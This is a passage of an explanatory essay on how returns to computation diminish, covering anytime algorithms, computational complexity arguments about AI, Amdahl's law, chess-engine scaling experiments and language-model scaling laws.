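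Returns also depend on where an agent directs its computation. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) describes a program for the board game Othello that chose its search steps by their estimated value. This program soundly beat one using alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines which can't affect the choice of move, and it examined significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions with the same formula, so the difference came from which positions each examined. A curve of results against computation therefore describes one search method, and a better method may have a higher curve.

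### Anytime algorithms and their profiles

An *anytime algorithm* gives an answer whenever someone interrupts it, and the answer tends to improve with running time. Its *performance profile* is the curve of expected answer quality against running time. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys their use for tasks where computing the optimal answer is infeasible or takes more computation than it is worth. Horvitz had complained that theorists judged algorithms by how long they took to finish and treated unfinished results as worthless, although even a partly sorted file can be useful. He also warned that methods with useful intermediate results usually take longer to finish.

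Most profiles flatten for reasons that depend little on the particular program. One is that a sensible designer makes the program take the most useful steps early, so the remaining steps are less useful. Another is averaging, as with the engineer's repeated measurements. A program that estimates a quantity from random samples needs a hundred times as many samples to cut its typical error to a tenth.

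Random search slows down for a different reason. If a program generates solutions at random and keeps the best, the thousandth has a one-in-a-thousand chance of beating all the earlier ones. On average, the program finds a new best about 7 times in its first thousand attempts and about 14 times in its first million. If quality follows a bell curve, each tenfold increase in attempts also brings a smaller gain. The best of ten attempts lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred 2.5, and the best of a thousand 3.2.

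Not every profile has this shape. When a thief tries a lock's 10,000 possible codes one after another, each attempt adds the same amount to the overall chance of success. A program searching for a proof may make no visible progress for days and then find one.

When a profile does bend downwards throughout, an agent should stop when the gain from another minute falls to the cost of a minute. Suppose a delivery company's route planner saves another $50 in fuel each time its running time doubles, and computing costs $1 a minute. After *t* minutes, one more minute saves about 50/(t · ln 2), or 72/*t* dollars, so the planner should stop after about 72 minutes. If the price of computing falls to $0.10 a minute, the planner should run for about 720 minutes. The company still spends $72 on computing, but its fuel savings rise by 50 · log₂(10), or about $166. With logarithmic returns, then, the best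 budget doesn't depend on the price of computing. A company that keeps raising its computing budget must be expecting something else, such as higher stakes.

Systems that combine several anytime algorithms must also divide the available time among them, which is the main subject of Zilberstein's survey. A delivery robot might have ten seconds to recognise the obstacles around it and plan a route. If it spends nearly all of that time on planning, it will plan an excellent route from inaccurate information about the street. The best division is the one at which an extra tenth of a second would help equally in either task. If the planner's profile is flat, so that more planning time barely improves the route, the robot may just need to recognise obstacles more accurately.

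### How the problem sets the curve

The returns to more computation depend partly on the problem. Let *n* be the size of an instance, such as the number of items in a list, and suppose an agent receives 1,000 times as much computation. If the computation required grows in proportion to *n*, the agent can handle instances 1,000 times as large. If it grows as *n*², the new size *m* satisfies *m*² = 1,000 · *n*², so *m* is √1,000 ≈ 32 times *n*. If it grows as 2ⁿ, then 2^*m* = 1,000 · 2^*n*, so *m* is *n* + log₂(1,000), or about *n* + 10.

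| Cost for size *n* | Example | Largest size with 1,000 times the computation | With a million times | New size if the old limit was 50, with 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | Looking for one item in an unsorted list | 1,000 times as large | 1,000,000 times | 50,000 |
| n² | Comparing every item with every other | 32 times as large | 1,000 times | 1,581 |
| n³ | Multiplying two tables of numbers by the school method | 10 times as large | 100 times | 500 |
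| 2ⁿ | Trying every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices | 10 units larger | 20 units larger | 60 |

If the computation needed to solve a problem doubles with each unit of problem size, the largest size an agent can solve grows as the logarithm of its computation. The computation needed to search a game tree also grows exponentially with depth, because each further move ahead multiplies the number of positions. How much strength a chess program gains from searching one move deeper has to be measured.

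Each row describes a method, and several methods can solve the same problem. One way to find the shortest round trip through 20 cities is to compare all 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours. A method published by Michael Held and Richard Karp in 1962 stores the best partial tours and reuses them, which takes roughly 4 × 10⁸ steps. For 20 cities, switching to this method saves more time than a hundred-million-fold increase in computing power would. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of cities, so adding cities soon makes this method impractical too.

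### Do hard problems cap intelligence?

Computer scientists call a problem *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that solves an NP-hard problem exactly and quickly in every case, and most researchers believe none exists. The best-known example is the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Some writers conclude that such problems will keep even very advanced AI from achieving much more than people do.

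In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen reconstructs the argument that even a far better AI would change little. According to this argument, most tasks that an intelligent agent faces belong to computationally hard classes, and agents can solve only small instances of them. The best agent will therefore solve instances only slightly larger than its rivals can. This will bring it only slightly greater rewards, which have small consequences in the long run.

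The essay's main example is an argument by the technology writer Ramez Naam, who pointed out that in chemistry simulations, even the fastest and crudest methods need computation that grows with the square of the problem's size. He suggested that designing minds might be similar. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence aimed at, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2 ≈ 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70% of the AI's own level. Branwen objects that the AI could match its own level by copying itself. He also points out that Naam's projections hold the amount of computation fixed. An agent that can acquire more computers may go on improving, though each step would take more computation than the last.

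His broader reply is that every step of the argument is doubtful or false. Hardness results usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Programs have solved a travelling-salesman instance with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. A delivery company would gain little from removing that last fraction of a percent, which can take more computation than getting that close. Chess and Go are hard in the same formal sense as many mathematical problems, because their difficulty grows steeply with the size of the board, but machines play both far better than people do.

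An agent can also change the problem. If engineers can't make a warehouse robot see as well as a person does, they can paint lines on the floor for it to follow. Branwen's most elaborate example is codebreaking. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency got around strong encryption by stealing keys, tapping cables and tampering with computers while they were being shipped, without solving the mathematical problems behind the encryption. But the original argument has force when an agent can't get access to a key or a cable. The designers of the codes that withstood direct attack chose problems believed to be hard in typical cases as well as in the worst case, so a cleverer agent would gain little by attacking these codes directly.

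Branwen's remaining objection is that a small edge can be worth a lot. A horse can win the whole prize by a fraction of a second, and a 1% yearly advantage grows to 64% in fifty years. Repeated contests also enlarge an edge, so a player who wins 55% of games will win about 84% of 101-game matches. But a small edge grows this way only when relative performance decides the reward, or when the advantage lasts and compounds. A forecaster who reduces the error in a harvest estimate from 2% to 1.9% may gain nothing beyond the slightly better estimate.

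He also compares animals. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. He doubts that the benefit grew in proportion at each stage, yet the last increase came with control of the planet. This is loose evidence about returns, because nobody has a common scale of intelligence for these species, and by his own figures elephants have about three times as many neurons as people.

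A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI* argues that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially the average-case complexity of finding an approximate answer. Branwen's examples are compatible with that. They show that a task can belong to a hard complexity class without having a low limit on performance, but someone still has to work out how performance on each task improves with computation, given the instances that arise in practice and the accuracy people need.

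### What faster thinking can save

A faster agent can finish sooner, but factors outside the agent often limit how much sooner. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described how the part of a program that doesn't speed up limits the gain from processing the rest faster, and the same reasoning applies to a project.

Suppose an agent needs 100 days for a project, 90 of them for thinking and 10 for waiting while experiments run. If it thinks *s* times faster, the thinking takes 90/*s* days and the waiting still takes 10. More generally, if thinking takes up a fraction *p* of the original time,

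overall speed-up = 1/[(1 − p) + p/s].

| Speed of thinking | Days thinking | Days waiting | Total days | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 10 | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.09 | 9.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If an agent spends 90 days of a 100-day project thinking, the first tenfold increase in its thinking speed saves 81 days, the second 8.1 and the third 0.81. Faster thinking can't make the whole project more than ten times faster, because the other 10 days remain. This limit depends heavily on *p*, the share of the original time spent thinking. If the agent spent only 10% of its time thinking, infinitely fast thought would shorten the project from 100 days to 90.

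Amdahl's law assumes that the waiting time is fixed, but a fast agent could shorten it by running experiments side by side, or by designing each one more carefully and so needing fewer. If this halved the waiting to 5 days, the greatest possible speed-up would be 20. During the original 10 days of waiting, an agent that thinks 1,000 times faster could do the equivalent of 27 years of ordinary thinking. The value of that thinking would depend on what the agent already knows, since extra thought about too little data also has diminishing returns. The law's limit is therefore firm for a fixed plan but weaker for an agent that can revise its plan. Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies, in which slow sectors hold back fast ones.

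### One fast agent or many copies

A computer that runs a thousand times faster can do the work of a thousand ordinary ones by taking their tasks in turn, provided it has enough memory. A thousand ordinary computers can't always match the fast one, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. Suppose a calculation has a million steps, and its longest chain of dependent steps has 10,000. The fast computer would finish 1,000 times sooner than one ordinary computer. Ordinary computers sharing the work could finish at most 100 times sooner, however many there were, because they would still have to do those 10,000 steps one after another.

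Many copies do as well as one fast agent when the work splits into independent parts, such as testing a thousand candidate designs against the same requirements. Many tasks split only partly, and measurements of parallel search in chess and of repeated sampling from language models show how much is lost by using many copies instead of one faster agent.

Several copies can be better than one faster agent when the work involves waiting for the outside world or acting in many places, since a very fast doctor still has only one pair of hands. Groups can also outvote an individual's mistakes if the mistakes are independent. Identical copies of one program lack much of this benefit because they tend to make the same mistakes.

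Running several processors in parallel usually costs less than running one faster. In an idealised chip, halving the clock rate also allows a lower voltage, and power consumption falls to about an eighth. Two such chips do as much total work as one at full speed, using a quarter of the power. Partly for this reason, manufacturers stopped raising clock rates quickly in the mid-2000s and put more processors on each chip. Growth in computation since then has come mainly from doing more operations in parallel.

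### Deadlines and races

Amdahl's law measures the time saved, but the same saving isn't always equally useful. If a computer takes 36 hours to forecast the weather 24 hours ahead, the forecast arrives too late to use. A computer 20% faster would still miss the deadline, while one twice as fast would finish in 18 hours and give people six hours' notice. The first doubling of speed therefore provides almost all the benefit.

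Being first can matter even without a fixed deadline. Suppose two companies are racing for a patent. Each expects to need 100 days, but luck typically shifts each one's finish by 10 days either way. If one company cuts its expected time by 5 days, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 64%. For a patent worth $100 million, those 5 days are worth about $14 million, even if finishing 5 days earlier would have no value without a rival.

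The advantage still has diminishing returns. A lead of 20 days gives a 92% chance of winning, and 40 days gives more than 99%, so the second 20 days add less than 8 percentage points. The gain also disappears if the rival speeds up by the same amount, because the chances are then even again. Both companies would have paid for speed, and the public would get the invention only slightly sooner. Speed in a race can therefore be worth much more to one competitor than to everyone together.

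### The physical limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT · ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip used by many AI developers, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second on 700 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. But each operation erases many bits. If it erases around a thousand, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy for those erasures. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go below Landauer's minimum, but nobody has built a practical one.

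The speed of light limits serial speed more tightly. During one cycle of a 5-gigahertz processor, light travels 6 centimetres, about twice the width of a large chip, and signals in the chip's wires travel more slowly. Processors of today's size therefore can't run many times faster if a signal has to cross the chip in each cycle. Smaller processors could, if engineers found ways to remove the heat. Across a data centre 100 metres long, a signal takes at least a third of a microsecond, or about 1,700 cycles. A larger machine can do more in total, but steps that depend on its distant parts take longer.

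Closing the whole 240,000-fold energy gap would allow about 18 doublings of computation for the same electricity. If a task needs computation proportional to its size, this would allow instances 240,000 times as large, but if it needs 2ⁿ steps for an instance of size n, the instances could be only about 18 units larger.

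## Experiments with game-playing programs

The value of those 18 doublings depends on how much each one improves the results, and researchers have measured this most precisely in games. A game has fixed rules and a definite result, so nobody has to judge how good a performance was. Perfect play exists, even in games where nobody can find it. An experimenter can also double a program's thinking time without changing anything else and play thousands of games, enough to detect differences that luck would hide in a short match.

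### Games at or near their ceiling

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Their computers worked backwards from the end of the game and stored the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forwards from the opening position until every line needed for the proof ended in this database. The work took from 1989 to 2007. A program that follows the proof can't lose, and more knowledge, computation or speed couldn't improve its result against a perfect opponent.

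A checkers program that relies on the proof could still improve against weaker opponents, because the proof only secures a draw and doesn't show how to set traps. Human players had come close to perfect play without any proof. Marion Tinsley, who dominated checkers from the 1950s until the early 1990s, lost only a handful of serious games in more than forty years.

Heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, is nearly solved. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that played against itself on 4,800 processors for 68 days, gradually shifting towards the choices that would have earned more. The best possible opponent could win, on average, less than a thousandth of the larger compulsory bet per hand against the resulting strategy. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years couldn't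 show with confidence that it had any weakness. More computation would reduce the remaining loss, but players wouldn't notice the difference, so the program has reached a practical ceiling.

### Doubling a chess program's thinking time

Nobody has solved chess, so the chess experiments measure how much play still improves with more computation. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories ran the first of them with Belle, the world computer champion of 1980. Belle searched a fixed number of plies (moves by one side), and each additional ply multiplied the work by about 5.5. In Thompson's experiment, published in 1982, versions of Belle searching between 3 and 8 plies each played 20 games against a version searching one ply deeper. The extra ply was worth 246 Elo points on average, or roughly 100 per doubling of computation, and its value didn't shrink with depth. In a larger experiment the next year,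 every version from 4 to 9 plies played 20 games against every other. The average gain was 217 points per ply, with a slight hint of smaller gains at greater depths.

Heinz (2000) pointed out in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* that these matches were far too short to determine the shape of the curve. In one, the 5-ply version scored 14.5 out of 20 against the 4-ply version, a lead of about 170 rating points. By the formula Heinz uses for margins of error, the true lead could have been anywhere from about 20 to 430 points. He estimated that each match would need at least 1,000 games.

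Heinz then ran matches of that length with the commercial program Fritz 6, which played 14,650 games against copies of itself that searched one ply less. Searching 7 plies instead of 6 gained the program 169 points, and searching 12 instead of 11 gained it 84. From the first of these two matches to the second, the deeper version's wins fell from 55% to 36% of games and draws rose from 36% to 52%, while losses stayed near 11%. Heinz could conclude with 95% confidence that the gains were smaller at the greater depths, but not how fast they declined.

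Search depth has since become a poor measure of computation, because modern programs discard most moves early and follow a few lines much further. According to the developers of Stockfish, the leading free chess program, version 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per ply on average when it searches to depth 50. Later experimenters have therefore fixed either the number of positions searched per move or the time per move.

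Laskos's *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)* describes matches between two copies of Houdini 3, one of the strongest chess programs of the early 2010s, in which one copy examined twice as many positions per move as the other. The early matches had 5,000 games and the later ones 1,000.

| Positions per move | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain | Wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
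| 4,000 against 2,000 | 77% | 16% | 7% | 303 | 11.0 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 63% | 27% | 9% | 208 | 6.6 |
| 256,000 against 128,000 | 47% | 43% | 10% | 136 | 4.7 |
| 2 million against 1 million | 34% | 57% | 8% | 93 | 4.1 |
| 16 million against 8 million | 26% | 67% | 7% | 68 | 3.9 |

The gain from each doubling fell from 303 Elo points for the first to 79 for the eleventh and 68 for the thirteenth. If returns were logarithmic, the gain would have stayed constant, so these returns diminish faster than logarithmically on the Elo scale.

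Laskos also estimated the rating of perfect play by fitting a formula to the gains and summing its values over infinitely many further doublings. The sum was finite, which put the ceiling at about 4,870 points on a rating list where Houdini 3 stood at 3,170. His simpler formula, which matches the measured gains about as well, puts the ceiling between 4,540 and 4,590. Laskos rejected that estimate because he didn't trust the simpler formula at very large numbers of positions. The measured doublings don't show which formula is right at those numbers, so the estimated ceiling depends on the choice of formula.

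In 2021 Michael Hippke built a similar ladder with Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, by repeatedly halving its computation. At the top, the version with 90 seconds per game led the version with 45 seconds by only 14 points, when chess programmers usually expect about 70 from a doubling. That match had 100 games. Even if four in five were draws, the margin of error would be about 30 points either way, so the result is compatible with no gain or a gain of 40. The matches lower on the ladder had more games and clearly show the gain per doubling shrinking as computation increases. Stockfish's gain dropped below 70 points at about 1 million positions per move, and Houdini's only at about 8 million.

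### The effect of the opponent

All of these experiments matched a program against itself. This holds everything except the computation equal, but it can overstate or understate the value of extra search. Both versions evaluate positions by the same formula, so the one that searches deeper finds most of what its opponent finds and a little more, and it can exploit exactly the mistakes that come from searching less. The same extra search may be worth less against a different program, which makes other mistakes. But the two versions also share weaknesses, so a weakness that more search would fix, and that a different opponent would exploit, may never affect the result.

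Adding up the results of a series of such matches also adds up their distortions. In the discussion of Laskos's results, another forum member, Uri Blass, suspected that a program with four times the computation would beat the original by less than the sum of the margins from two separate doublings. Laskos expected slightly more than the sum, but neither had played the matches needed to settle the question.

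Marco Meloni tried to reduce the problem by tying his ratings to a different program. For *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, he ran more than 110,000 games, some of them between Stockfish 13 and Fruit, a program from the 2000s whose strength against people was roughly known. Stockfish's rating almost flattened out as its search approached 256 million positions per move. But where Fruit was too weak to compete, Meloni matched Stockfish against itself, so the upper part of his curve has the same weakness as the other ladders. He also played only a few hundred games at the highest setting.

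### Draws and the apparent ceiling

In the Elo system, a draw counts as half a point for each side, and strong programs draw most of their games. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The victory is convincing, but the winner's score is only 58.5%, which corresponds to a lead of about 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the same wins and losses would give a lead of about 390 points.

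Between the seventh doubling and the thirteenth, Houdini's gain per doubling fell by half, from 136 points to 68, while its wins per loss fell only from 4.7 to 3.9. Draws account for most of that decline. They can't account for all of the earlier decline, because wins per loss had already fallen from 11.0 to 4.7 by the seventh doubling.

Developers make differences in strength visible again by starting test games from unbalanced openings, which give one side a clear advantage but leave it uncertain whether that side will win or draw. The programs play each opening twice, swapping colours so that each gets the better side once.

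Stockfish's developers compared version 17, from 2024, with version 14, from 2021, using both kinds of opening. Version 17 always had 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move. Version 14 had the same time in one match and four, six or eight times as much in the others. Each match consisted of 35,840 pairs of games, and a program won a pair if it scored more than one point out of two.

| Version 14's time | Version 17's Elo lead, balanced openings | Version 17's Elo lead, unbalanced openings | Pairs won per pair lost, balanced | Pairs won per pair lost, unbalanced |
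|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 72 | 164 | 103 | 156 |
| 4 times | 19 | 88 | 9.9 | 9.6 |
| 6 times | 12 | 63 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 8 times | 7 | 46 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

From balanced openings, eight times the thinking time reduced version 17's lead from 72 points to 7. The lead was this small because 92% of the pairs ended level. Version 17 still won three pairs for every one it lost, so the small lead does not show that both programs were playing almost perfectly. From unbalanced openings, the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost was almost the same, but only 49% of the pairs ended level and the lead was 46 points.

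A second set of matches, with 10 seconds per game, gives a rough estimate of how much draws exaggerate the decline in returns. From balanced openings, eight times the thinking time raised version 14's strength by 123 Elo points at 10 seconds per game and by 64 at 60 seconds, a drop of almost half. Measured by the logarithm of the ratio of pairs won to pairs lost, the drop was only about a sixth. So returns to thinking time do diminish, but much of the flattening on the Elo scale comes from how it counts draws.

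For some purposes, the flattening is still real. Nearly all experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. In a game from the normal starting position, a better move gains nothing if the result would be a draw either way. The Elo lead of 7 is therefore the right figure for a team trying to win a championship from ordinary openings. The number of pairs won is more useful for judging whether the newer program still finds better moves.

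However draws are scored, version 14 needs about six times as much time as the newer version to make the match level at the 10-second setting and, by extrapolation, about sixteen times as much at the 60-second setting. Three years of improvements to the program were therefore equivalent to a larger increase in time when the games were longer. This may be because each doubling of time adds less playing strength in long games, or because the newer version makes better use of a long search.

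The newest ratings are consistent with these results. In March 2026, Computer Chess Index (2026), a website that rates programs, put Stockfish 18 ahead of Stockfish 8 by 521 points in games of 8 seconds and by 348 in games of 60 seconds. In the 60-second games, which start from ordinary openings, the rating rose by only 22 points between version 15 in April 2022 and version 18 in January 2026, and by only 10 between versions 17 and 18, which suggests that progress has nearly stopped. But the Stockfish developers' own tests suggest steady progress. They report that version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17 and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. For version 19, the Stockfish release announcement gives a further gain of up to 44 points and more than three times as many pairs won as lost.

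### Many processors, one processor and memory

Chess also allows a direct comparison between many processors and one processor that runs for longer. In 60-second games, an older version of Stockfish with eight threads, which are parallel streams of computation, beat the single-threaded version by 179 points. A single thread with eight times as long beat the same single-threaded version by 218 points. If each doubling of time adds the same number of points within this range, using eight threads was equivalent to multiplying the thinking time by about five and a half instead of eight.

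The loss arises because a chess search uses early results to decide which lines to skip. Parallel threads start on some lines before those results are available, and they sometimes repeat one another's work. The waste grows with the number of threads but shrinks as the search gets longer. With 64 threads and very short games, Stockfish had to search about twice as many positions to match the play of a single thread. The developers' extrapolation to the long games of computer championships suggests an efficiency of 80% or more even with over 300 threads, but no measurements at that scale support this. Chess search can therefore be divided among processors much more efficiently than a calculation with a long chain of dependent steps.

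Extra thinking time helps a program more when it has enough memory. Stockfish stores positions it has already examined so that it needn't examine them again. When the developers cut this store from 64 megabytes to 1, version 15.1 lost 48 points in 60-second games and about 94 points in games four times as long, because a longer search produces more results worth keeping. An experimenter who increased the time but left the memory small would see returns diminish faster than they would with enough memory, and could wrongly conclude that search itself had reached a limit.

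### Knowledge against search

At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle tied with Chaos, a program that used chess knowledge to choose which moves to examine. Belle won the playoff convincingly. In *Computer Chess and Search*, Tony Marsland calls this win perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge.

Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, treated search and knowledge as partial substitutes: the more a program has of one, the less it gains from adding more of the other. They reported diminishing returns to search in chess, checkers and Othello. They suggested that Thompson's results looked linear because the programs of the time made so many errors, over such long games, that the deeper-searching version always found enough of them to win. Heinz didn't think their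 evidence would survive a strict statistical test, though he later found the decline they expected in his own longer matches.

An older experiment gave a similar result. Hans Berliner's team at Carnegie Mellon University compared their chess machine Hitech with Lotech, a version of it with less chess knowledge. Searching one ply (one player's move) deeper raised Lotech's rating by 232 points and Hitech's by 195, as one would expect if knowledge can replace search. But each match had only 16 games, so the difference may be due to chance.

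Databases of perfect endgame play provide better evidence. Access to the databases for up to six pieces raised Stockfish 6's rating by about 15 points in fast games. The gain was 7 points for version 12, the first to judge positions with a neural network, and fewer than 3 for version 15. The databases were perfect in every test, but the later versions could already play most of those endings well enough without them.

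In Meloni's tests, Stockfish 13 played as well with its neural network as with the older, hand-written formula while examining a sixteenth as many positions, provided the search was long. With fewer than about 700 positions per move, the network gave no advantage. The network halved the program's speed, so in games with equal time the benefit was 50 to 60 points instead of about 100.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Hex has no draws, so they don't complicate the results as they do in chess. Jones trained programs by self-play on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling. Returns stayed nearly logarithmic until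 the programs approached perfect play, and then the gains stopped. These results come only from boards small enough for the programs to reach perfect play.

He also found that ten times as much training compute could replace about fifteen times as much thinking time. A program is trained once but uses thinking time at every move, so heavy training is worthwhile if it will play many games. This substitution stops working once the program examines only one position per move, because there is no search left to cut.

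Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a neural network to play chess without looking ahead. They had the chess program Stockfish 16 estimate the value of 15.3 billion moves from 10 million human games, and they trained the network to predict these estimates. On each turn, the network estimated the value of every legal move once and played the move with the highest estimate. Nearly every game soon reached positions that weren't in the training data, so the network couldn't rely on remembered moves. It still achieved a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

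The network was rated only 2,299 against other programs on the same site, so a rating depends on the opponents. Stockfish was rated 2,713 against programs when given 50 milliseconds per move, the same time it had used to produce the training data. That data had taken 8,864 days of computation, and the network stored a compressed and slightly inaccurate version of the results. Making the network larger helped less and less. In a tournament among programs, raising the number of adjustable values from 9 million to 136 million added 234 points, and doubling that number added another 40.

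Search still helped programs with extensive stored knowledge. Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that had learned from games against itself. Its tournament rating was 2,418 without search and 2,858 with a search of 400 steps. How a program divides its search time also matters. Stockfish was about 225 points stronger with 1.5 seconds for a whole position than with 50 milliseconds for each legal move, although the total time was roughly the same. With the time pooled, it could use more of it on the moves that looked best.

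In an informal test of 53 games reported by Jon Mike (2019), in *Leela vs Stockfish*, Leela relied on stored knowledge, examining only one position per move, and scored 91.5% against Stockfish 10, which examined 750. In another informal test, Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, found that an earlier Leela network gained only 1 to 7 points from each doubling beyond 400,000 positions per move. Later programs have played much better chess, so this plateau was specific to that network.

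### How much people gain from thinking longer

People also play better with more time. Chabris and Hearst (2003), in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, used a chess program to check hundreds of games that the same 23 grandmasters played at rapid and traditional slow paces. The players made substantially more blunders, and larger ones, in the rapid games.

Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search in Time-Constrained Expert Problem Solving*, examined exhibitions in which world champion Garry Kasparov played four to eight strong opponents at once. He had a fraction of his usual time for each move and performed about 100 rating points below his tournament level. If time had been the only difference, each doubling of his time would have been worth roughly 35 to 50 points. He also had to keep several games in mind, so the effect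 of time alone may have been smaller. Gobet and Simon concluded that an expert's strength comes mainly from recognising familiar patterns, which takes little time. But a 100-point advantage is large among grandmasters, since the stronger player scores 64% on average.

Chess players could gain a lot from extra thinking time even if their results in blitz, where each player has about five minutes for the whole game, closely predict their ratings at normal speed. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, found that blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in those ratings, so the best slow players are mostly the best fast players too. If every player gained 200 points from an extra hour, the ranking would stay the same and blitz would predict it perfectly.

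Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, used a chess program to estimate how much deeper search would improve the choice of move in positions from more than 12 million online games. Players spent longer on the positions where deeper search helped more, and this tendency was greater among stronger players. This is roughly how players should spend their time according to the theory of the value of computation, although deeper search may not help a person in the same positions where it helps a program.

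The finding also shows why ordinary game records are poor evidence about returns to thinking. People think longest about difficult positions and make many of their mistakes there, so long thought can appear to cause bad moves. An experimenter has to vary thinking time independently of the position, as programmers do with Stockfish.

### Open-ended tasks

A chess program starts with an exact model of its world. It can try any move on an internal board and compute the resulting position without error, so it can use every additional second to test more moves reliably. A chemist who thinks for another hour about a reaction may still have to carry it out to learn what happens. For such tasks, the curves from chess overstate how much thinking time alone can help.

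Games can also understate the value of further progress. A rating measures performance against opponents, and a checkers player who never loses can't improve its results against a perfect opponent. A better battery is useful whether or not it beats a competitor's, and no rule fixes the best possible battery in advance. Games also fix the legal moves, so a chess program in a lost position can't invent a new piece, whereas engineers can often change the task itself.

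## Experiments with language models: training compute and thinking time

People use language models for many open-ended tasks, but most of a model's training consists of predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/7 would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95. Developers can compute the loss automatically for any amount of text, so returns to training compute are almost as easy to measure as returns to search in chess.

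### The scaling law for training

The standard formula for the loss after training is

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

*N* is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers find the five constants by training many models of different sizes and fitting the formula to their losses. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. *E* is the loss that would remain if the model and the text were infinitely large.

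In 2024, Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated *E* at about 1.82, *a* at 0.35 and *b* at 0.37. The table applies these estimates to four models. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so each model takes a hundred times as much compute to train as the one above it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative compute | Removable loss | Total loss | Improvement |
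|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 1 | 0.81 | 2.63 | |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 100 | 0.36 | 2.17 | 0.45 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10,000 | 0.16 | 1.97 | 0.20 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1,000,000 | 0.07 | 1.89 | 0.09 |

Each hundredfold increase in training compute removes about 56% of the loss that more training could still remove, so the returns, measured in loss, diminish faster than logarithmically.

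### What the floor means for ability

*E* corresponds to the entropy of natural text, as *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) explains. Most sentences can continue in several ways, and no reader can know which one the writer chose. A loss of 1.82 is equivalent to guessing among about six equally likely tokens, and the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model in the table is equivalent to guessing among about seven.

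The small gap between six and seven can reflect large differences in ability. In a proof of 1,000 tokens, perhaps ten determine whether the argument works. If a better model reduces the loss on those ten tokens from 3 to 0.1, the average loss over the proof falls by only about 0.03.

A model at the floor would also predict what people write as well as possible, including their mistakes. Later training can reward correct answers directly, so *E* limits how well a model can predict that kind of text, but not what a system can do in mathematics or medicine. No one has observed *E*. It is extrapolated from models whose loss is still above it, and the best-known earlier estimate was 1.69. The difference between the two estimates is almost as large as the whole removable loss of the 70-billion-parameter model.

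### How the estimates have changed

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, who reported the power law for language models in 2020, advised developers to spend most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who introduced the formula with *E* in 2022, concluded instead that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained with about the same compute but on less than a quarter as much text. The disappointing returns some developers had been getting from larger models were partly due to too little training text.

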